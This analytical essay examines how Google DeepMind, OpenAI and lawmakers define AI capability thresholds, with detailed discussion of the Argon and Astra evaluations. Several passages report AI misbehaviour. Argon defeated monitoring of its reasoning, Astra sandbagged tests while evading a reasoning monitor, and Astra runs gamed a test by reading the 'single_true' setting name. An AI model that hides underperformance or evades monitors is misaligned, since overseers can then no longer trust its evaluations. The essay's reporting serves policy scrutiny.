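Google can measure the risk its release adds against a baseline that changes as other companies release models, even though the CCL's own baseline is fixed. For example, the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack might be 1% without generative AI and rise to 2% after another company releases a poorly protected model. If Google then releases an equally capable model with somewhat better safeguards, the chance might rise to 2.1%. Google's model has still reached the CCL, because the definition compares it with a world without generative AI. But Google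 can count its release as adding only 0.1 percentage points, although the total risk has more than doubled.

This correctly describes what Google's release changes. Strong safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can easily use another. But every company can reason this way, and each release then makes the next one look safer. If the other company withdrew its model or fixed its protections, the case for Google's lighter safeguards would weaken. The framework allows Google to revise its assessment after release, but by then people may depend on the product.

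Google DeepMind argues that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. For the ML R&D levels, it lists other companies' models among the considerations for security, but not among those for safeguards on use.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon and Carbon

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level (CCL), according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. The alert threshold is designed to be reached before the CCL, so a model can reach it without reaching the CCL.

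The judgement on Gemini 4 Argon in October was less definite. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's summary, where it says it "cannot rule out" the model, without safeguards, "approaching" the cyber CCL, the weapons CCL for biological information, and the stealth TCL.

"Approaching" a level is weaker than reaching it, and "cannot rule out" weakens the statement further. The stealth TCL adds more uncertainty because its definition also contains "cannot rule out". The framework has one rule for models that have reached a level and another for models that have not, but no explicit rule for cases where the company is unsure. Google still added safeguards in response to Argon's new capabilities.

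Mowshowitz reports two findings directly relevant to the stealth level. Argon was much more often aware that it was being tested, which is a form of situational awareness and makes low scores on other tests harder to trust. It could also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it had a motive to, though this hurt its performance on hard tasks. Under version 3.0, the second finding would have been a reason to ask whether Argon was near instrumental reasoning level 2.

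Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, which keeps Argon below the acceleration level. The report also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. The two findings are compatible because speeding up a few steps may do little for the whole process.

Later that month Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that, without guardrails, it scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit them. Neither score establishes "sufficient uplift", since the same skills help defenders. Google gave Carbon first to a limited group of cyber defenders,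 which restricts who can misuse the model while the company learns more about it. Its safeguards build on Argon's. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, whose latest entry was dated 5 November, had a card for Argon but not for Carbon.

### Judgement in proportion

Google DeepMind defends its reliance on judgement by arguing that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so assessments will often be partly subjective. It also argues that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". For example, it recommends only Security Level 2+ for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, although states might want to steal it. It reasons that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, and that stronger security would slow down useful work. It leaves some safeguards unspecified until a model reaches a critical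 capability level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be needed.

A fixed score can become meaningless as tests age, and a company that had to treat every warning as a catastrophe would have a reason to make its warnings trigger late. But Google DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached a level, whether the safeguards are enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. All the leading companies are moving towards "holistic" assessments, which Mowshowitz argues work with a strong safety culture and fail completely without one. The decisions so far had seemed reasonable to Mowshowitz, who still complained that no company was willing to commit to anything. Mowshowitz also found Argon's table of thresholds confusing and often could not tell what the scores in the report meant.

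Outside reviewers can test such judgements if the company publishes its argument. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the company's public case that a model was incapable of scheming. They warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken developers' arguments about their own models, and they found new concerns that materially affected the scope of the case. Such a review is more pressing because Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the stealth level.

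## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical", in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI defines "severe" with figures: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

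| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, *or* devises and carries out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", *or* produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months |
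| What follows | High-standard security, plus safeguards against misuse before release for cybersecurity | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI could detect the two Critical conditions for self-improvement at different times. It calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, because the company could in principle recognise such an agent before it had changed anything. But the framework does not specify which scientists the agent must outperform, or on how much of their work. The fivefold speed-up is a lagging indicator. OpenAI's example is making the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The speed-up is easier to check, but by the time OpenAI could confirm that it had lasted "several months", the company might already have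 several new generations of models.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold set in advance. Experts can then investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs the results using "holistic judgment" and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A model can therefore fall short of an indicative threshold and still receive the label.

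The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and warned that AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automated anything. It said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing the framework, OpenAI decided that a model had met the Critical threshold.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

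On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. The company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, initially giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced security capabilities.

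The framework's requirement to "halt further development" applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so it may allow a shorter wait than the phrase suggests. OpenAI can argue that its August requirements were that standard. It is harder to tell whether they were strict enough, because the 2025 framework does not define the Critical standard and OpenAI wrote the requirements while it was preparing to release the model. The rule is also hard to apply to the three weeks of "cannot rule out". OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, so the duty to halt had arguably not begun, but the framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level.

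OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but one seems to have reached that level first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) promised to "evolve" the framework and said that the company needed an approach extending beyond the current one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. When OpenAI applied the cyber threshold to Astra in September, it still used the 2025 wording. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

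By November, OpenAI's practices had changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes structured safety arguments for training and two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to customers. It is unclear whether OpenAI has also rewritten the definitions of High and Critical.

Restrictions tied to a label can shift computing power to other models. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, its researchers used 59.2% less computing power for training and experiments with Astra-class models, but 17.2% more for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so the total barely changed.

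### How hard is "hardened"?

Hardening a system means configuring it to resist attack. Systems can be hardened to different degrees, and the difference between "reasonably hardened" in the High threshold and "hardened" in the Critical threshold is entirely a matter of judgement.

OpenAI's most direct evidence, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from tests that its own security experts supervised. The experts gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of two widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research, because the threshold requires a model to work "without human intervention".

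Astra found unknown flaws in both products and turned them into working attacks. It needed less than 12 hours for the operating system, which was in a hardened configuration. It succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The first browser attack alone would have been much weaker evidence about hardened systems.

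Irregular, a security company that OpenAI hired to test Astra independently, used a much larger set of targets and came to a more limited conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one success, Astra took over part of a common browser, but the testers had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users would have.

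These results are compatible. Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI meant by "hardened". The two teams also used different targets and gave the model different help. For instance, OpenAI's tests allowed web access, while Irregular's ran without public internet access. Without a shared definition of "hardened", an outsider cannot tell how much of the difference comes from what each team meant by the word and how much from how they tested.

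But the verdict depends on what "hardened" means. If a hardened system is a widely used product with its normal protections switched on, OpenAI's two successes are good evidence for the first Critical condition, although two products are not obviously "many". If it is a system with every available protection, Irregular's result counts against the verdict. OpenAI summarized its finding by saying that Astra could exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems", which suggests the looser reading and leaves out the requirement that the systems be critical.

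The looser reading was the more cautious choice. It led to protection during development for a model that a stricter reader might have left at High, and Irregular itself concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Critical is the top level, so if a later model can defeat the fully hardened targets that Astra could not, it will receive the same label, although it may need much stronger safeguards.

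Difficulty labels in the tests have a similar problem. Irregular grouped its challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones and 39% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the expected difficulty rose, solving 14%, 15% and 17%. Readers can therefore infer less about a model's limits from the claim that it "can solve Hard challenges" than they might expect from the label.

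### A hardened network without defenders

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, added evidence that bears more on the second Critical condition, a novel attack given only a high-level goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike the weakly defended network AISI had used in April, this one had no route that its designers had deliberately left open. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they did original security research to reach it.

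CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. It also reports AISI's view that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both. Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence of reliability than one success against each of two products.

AISI built the partly hardened network with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the protections that were missing. The machines had automated protection, but there was no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they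 should have had to break into first. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards as well.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Whether the network counts as a "hardened target" depends on whether the term covers only technical protections or also the people who watch over them. AISI's result largely closes the gap that Irregular left open under the narrower meaning, but nobody has yet tested the claim under the broader one.

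### An "intern" below "High"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and judged that it did not reach High for AI self-improvement. Three days later, in *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It added that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. Readers could easily see a contradiction, because the 3.1 figure sounds like three assistants for each researcher, and High is the level at which each researcher has the equivalent of one.

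The two labels measure different things, so both statements can be true. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The High threshold instead describes a system's effect on the whole research staff, relative to 2024, and compares it with the help of a strong mid-career engineer. A system could easily meet the first definition without having the second effect.

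The 3.1 figure does not settle the matter, because it measures running time. OpenAI adds up the hours for which agents run and divides by eight, so an agent that runs through the night earns another workday or more, whatever it produces. To convert running time into a comparison with an engineer, one needs the value of an agent's day:

equivalent engineer-days = agent workdays × value of one agent workday relative to an engineer's

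With 3.1 agent workdays for each researcher, the agents supply the equivalent of one good engineer per researcher if an agent's day is worth about 32% of a good engineer's day. They supply 0.62 of an engineer if it is worth 20%, and 1.55 if it is worth 50%. OpenAI did not publish this percentage, and it probably varies a great deal between tasks.

The threshold also refers to *every* researcher, while 3.1 is an average for the organisation, where use of agents was very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A few people running many agents could account for much of the total, so the typical researcher may have had far less help than the average.

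OpenAI reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the intern label, whose definition includes human direction, and counts against High only if the interventions were substantial. A mid-career engineer also asks an occasional question during a day's work, but would be much less useful if a colleague had to spend three hours redirecting them. OpenAI published how often people intervened, but not how long the interventions took or how much expertise they required. The share also leaves out failed tasks, on which people may have spent time for nothing.

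These figures may be weak evidence about Astra in any case. The data on interventions run from January to July, before Astra was widely available within the company, and OpenAI restricted its use further in August. The data therefore mostly cover researchers working with earlier models, whereas the "below High" verdict concerns Astra. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist did connect the milestone with Astra, which he had welcomed as the intern he had wanted.

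### Thirty-two bugs out of 41

The system card supports the verdict on self-improvement with five tests. The test closest to daily research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of fixing 32 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but its written account does not give the threshold. With so few bugs, the 95% range around Astra's score runs from about 63% to 88%, so if the threshold were 80% or 85%, Astra could have reached it on a different selection of bugs.

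Debugging is also only one part of a research engineer's job. Other tests required Astra to write efficient code for OpenAI's own chips and speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI acknowledges that doing well on the small model does not show that Astra can design and run training at the largest scale. None of the five tests directly measures what the threshold describes, which is the impact on every researcher relative to 2024. OpenAI gave more relevant evidence in its post on research acceleration, where it described a "broader impression" among many of its staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research.

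This makes the "below High" verdict less reassuring. OpenAI set the High level partly because reaching it would suggest that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", yet by September the company was reporting signs of acceleration from a model family that it placed below that level. High was supposed to mark an earlier stage than fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", and in *Research acceleration* the company says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

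The score also supports the verdict only if Astra performed as well as it could, and Astra can hide deliberate underperformance much better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately missed. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately missed. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. It has not reported that Astra deliberately underperformed on the debugging test, and most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told Astra to underperform.

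The distinction made little difference for Astra, because a High rating in self-improvement requires High-standard security, and Astra's Critical cyber rating had already led to stricter controls. The distinction would matter more for a model that was excellent at research but unremarkable at cyberattacks.

### Better than four experts in five

OpenAI publishes its thresholds for biology, where High means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It suspects that a lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle for novices, so it tests whether models can troubleshoot experiments. Three of the four thresholds are based on the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of the experts tested.

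| Test | Experts used to set the threshold | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory procedures (108) | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
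| Unpublished laboratory procedures (156) | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The 80% in the third row is a score, not a percentile. It is the score a group of experts gets when their most common answer counts as the group's answer. This standard is harder to meet than it may appear, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

A percentile is much clearer than "expert-level", but it is less stable when the group is small. Among 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so replacing two or three people could move the threshold noticeably. The virology figure comes from a larger group but is approximate, because OpenAI took the score at the 78th percentile, 30.8%, and rounded it up.

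OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal may hide knowledge that a determined user could extract. It therefore counts refusals and partial answers as correct to get an upper limit on the model's score. On the hands-on test, this raised Astra's score from 38 to 54 out of 60, moving it from below the threshold to above it. A smaller adjustment would have had the same effect if it had assumed that Astra would do as well on the remaining questions as on the 44 it answered fully, where it got 38 right, or 86%.

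Astra passed three of the four thresholds after this adjustment, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. It is still uncertain whether a model that outscores most experts also helps a novice, and the mid-2025 laboratory trial was too small to settle the question. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

The Critical level for biology has no obvious human comparison group, because it includes helping experts create something new. OpenAI set its thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls several of the thresholds preliminary. For one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI used expert opinion to set the threshold at 0.60. Astra scored 0.40.

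### When a test wears out

As models improve, they saturate tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them. For this reason, OpenAI has retired both of the main tests it used to assess High cyber capability and is considering retiring two of the four High biology tests.

The definition of High would stay the same, but the evidence for the label would change. The two biology tests under consideration cover hands-on knowledge and unpublished procedures, and Astra passed both. Without them, it would have passed one test out of two instead of three out of four. OpenAI has no published rule for how many tests a model must pass, so Astra would probably keep the label, but a reader comparing two system cards might think the newer model was less dangerous. If OpenAI chose harder replacements, the share of tests passed could fall further with no change in the model.

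There are often good reasons to drop a test. One of the Critical biology tests that OpenAI retired asked models to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The models were not told how many would, but some versions of Astra in training worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". Another retired test scored DNA designs against the predictions of older AI models, so a new model might have improved its score by imitating the older models' mistakes. OpenAI reported Astra's results on both tests one last time beside its results on the new tests, which helps readers distinguish a change in the tests from a change in the model.

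At the end of November, OpenAI proposed thresholds that would rest partly on a more general measurement. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people until safeguards improve. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, using benchmarks based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

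perplexity = exp(−average log-probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Measuring perplexity doesn't require human experts or a test on which models can reach the top score, but developers can compare results only if they use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way. A lower perplexity doesn't show which dangerous skills a model has gained or whether people can still follow its reasoning. OpenAI would let the limits change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, so a model over the limit one year could be under it the next.

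## Capability labels in law

When a company's own policy contains a vague threshold, the company decides what it means. A law must also work for companies that would rather not be covered and can pay lawyers to argue that they aren't. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have therefore relied heavily on measurable quantities, namely computing power and revenue. The European Union's AI Act also sorts models by a capability label, "high-impact capabilities".

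### The most advanced models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as a risk of serious harm to public health or security across the EU. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the British government defined "frontier AI" in much the same way in 2023, by comparison with "today's most advanced models".

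When a law defines a class of models relative to the most advanced ones, the class is meant to change over time. This keeps the extra duties on the newest models, which people understand least, without a new law each year. But a model can leave the class without becoming any safer. A 2026 model that could help a novice make a weapon could still do so in 2028, when it might be far behind the most advanced models.

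The definition also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced" and whether a capability is "recorded" if only the developer of an unreleased model knows about it.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, suggested a test. They took the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used a statistical method to find the weighted sum that best captures general capability:

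| Benchmark | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

To get a model's score, a tester multiplies each result (as a fraction, so 70% is 0.7) by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. A regulator would pick a reference model on the border of the class, and any model that scored at least as high would have high-impact capabilities. If the reference model were OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, the threshold would be 0.99.

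To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would first screen out models that do badly on single benchmarks, for instance below 40% on the science questions. This could exclude models that the formula would place above the threshold. A model with 70% on knowledge, 38% on science, 80% on mathematics and 95% on programming would score 1.53, well above the threshold, but would fail the screen. The cut-offs are only illustrative, but any such screen favours models with uneven scores.

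Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and they accept that some models would then drop out of the class. Their method makes the label measurable once someone has chosen the reference model, a choice they leave to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk.

### Ten septillion operations

The AI Act also has a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is:

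training operations = 6 × number of parameters × pieces of text processed

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore calculate before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold, which no capability test allows. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the best available measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because developers can calculate it in advance, it correlates with capability, and outsiders can verify it.

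The correlation is imperfect, so the figure creates only a rebuttable presumption under the Act. According to EY (2025), a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its size, training data and input types.

### California and New York

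California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act determine which models they cover by combining a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company, rather than by a label like "high-impact capabilities". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares some of the two laws' terms.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
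| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Developers that must publish a safety framework | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The compute threshold in both state laws is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside both state laws.

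Revenue is even easier to check than compute, and the threshold spares small developers the cost of the heaviest duties. But revenue does not measure capability, so a start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a model as dangerous as any on the market without having to publish a framework.

Neither state sets the capability thresholds itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. One is a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't define "expert-level", so the developer has to choose the experts and the test.

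SB 53 also requires the developer to follow its published framework, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, the companies that rewrote their thresholds in earlier sections would have had to explain each revision. The requirement to follow the framework may also encourage companies to write vague thresholds, because a prosecutor could easily prove that a company ignored a threshold of 80% on a named test, but would struggle to prove that a model "significantly helps" a novice.

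A company can also keep the framework it must legally follow separate from the one it presents as its real policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did this by writing a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. There may be good legal reasons for having two documents, but readers then have to check which one a given threshold comes from.

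### Too high and too low at once

A fixed compute threshold stops matching the capability it was meant to indicate, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Soon afterwards, the compute required would also fall below the European threshold.

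Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. By then, most of the models above that threshold would presumably be far from the most advanced.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes too high for a law about a fixed danger and too low for a law about the frontier. The AI Act's label is about the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold, but its purpose is to prevent harm, which suggests lowering it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. These arguably support opposite changes, since better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, while more efficient hardware lets more companies afford to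 exceed the threshold.

Regular review helps only if reviewers know which of these they are trying to track. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed a review process for the European figure, with ongoing assessment by regulators and experts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

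Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) offers a possible measure of the drift. It estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, which is much faster than the overall estimate.

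But this is the cost of running a model, whereas the laws count the operations used to train it. For example, by the formula above, training a model with a trillion parameters on 5 trillion pieces of text takes 3 × 10^25 operations, and so does training one with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion pieces. The two models therefore have the same status under all three laws, although the smaller one needs roughly a tenth of the computing to answer a question and is far cheaper to use. Cheaper chips or a price war would lower the cost further without changing the training count.

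Dividing the legal threshold by 13 each year would therefore be a mistake. But the figure does show how quickly a capability once limited to a few expensive models becomes affordable to nearly everyone, including people who would misuse it, and a threshold on training compute doesn't reflect that change.

### Waiting before a stronger model builds the next

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule that would depend much more directly on a capability label. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The quoted label is Amodei's wording, as quoted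 by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. News reports and summaries use "much stronger" or "significantly more powerful" instead.

The wording is adequate for an essay that Amodei calls an early outline. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had already said the company was still working out "if or how" Amodei's earlier ideas on pacing could become policy language, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A statute would have to specify at least what the model must exceed, when the wait begins and which uses it forbids.

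The comparison could be with the best model anywhere, in which case only the leading company ever has to wait and its competitors can catch up. It could also be with the developer's own previous model, which would make a company well behind the leader wait too. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that critics already accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that a market leader writes the rules to hold back its competitors. Using the developer's own previous model would give these critics more to complain about, though it would slow the whole field more.

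The law must also set a margin, and a company could stay under it by taking small steps. Suppose the margin is 10 points on some index, and a company whose best model scores 100 trains models that score 106, 112 and 118. None is 10 points better than the one before, so none has to wait. The law could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, in which case the model at 112 would trigger the rule.

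The index would also need to measure AI research ability specifically, because models that tie on a general index can differ widely at real work, as Epoch AI found. Companies might train models to do badly on the official test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects auditors to be able to detect this, for example by giving the model further training on research tasks. OpenAI's doubts about catching covert underperformance in Astra suggest that detection may be harder than the paper expects.

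Anthropic's voluntary version of the wait runs for 14 days after a model finishes training, but developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training. The law would have to specify whether a week of further training creates a new model that needs its own wait.

The forbidden use is perhaps the hardest to define. Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and he wants the law to draw a line between that and AI that builds its successor alone. Safety work would be exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that in Anthropic's voluntary version, the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will mix the two, and would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

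In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their computing power, with details such as the model and the data involved, and that auditors check the records. This would help an auditor see which model did what, but somebody would still have to decide whether a given job made the next model more capable.

The AI Futures Project suggested a rule that avoids capability labels. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. An inspector would need to know when training finished instead of the model's capability score. The rule would also restrict companies more when progress was fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be further behind the newest ones. Its drawback is that even trivial updates would have to wait. The group also considered capping the capability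 score of models used for research, but called that option more complicated.

### Too weak, too broad

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports Amodei's waiting period but wants a longer one. By Lifland's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. If minor improvements don't count as "significantly greater", the delay would be shorter. The rule's benefit therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly greater", which nobody has defined.

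If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout, the same milestones would be delayed by about two and four weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Others worry that such rules would cover too much. The Hyperdimensional blog post *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity shortly before the essay, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. But it warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies against any use of AI to improve AI, which is a long-standing practice, and that such policies would harm the economy and security.

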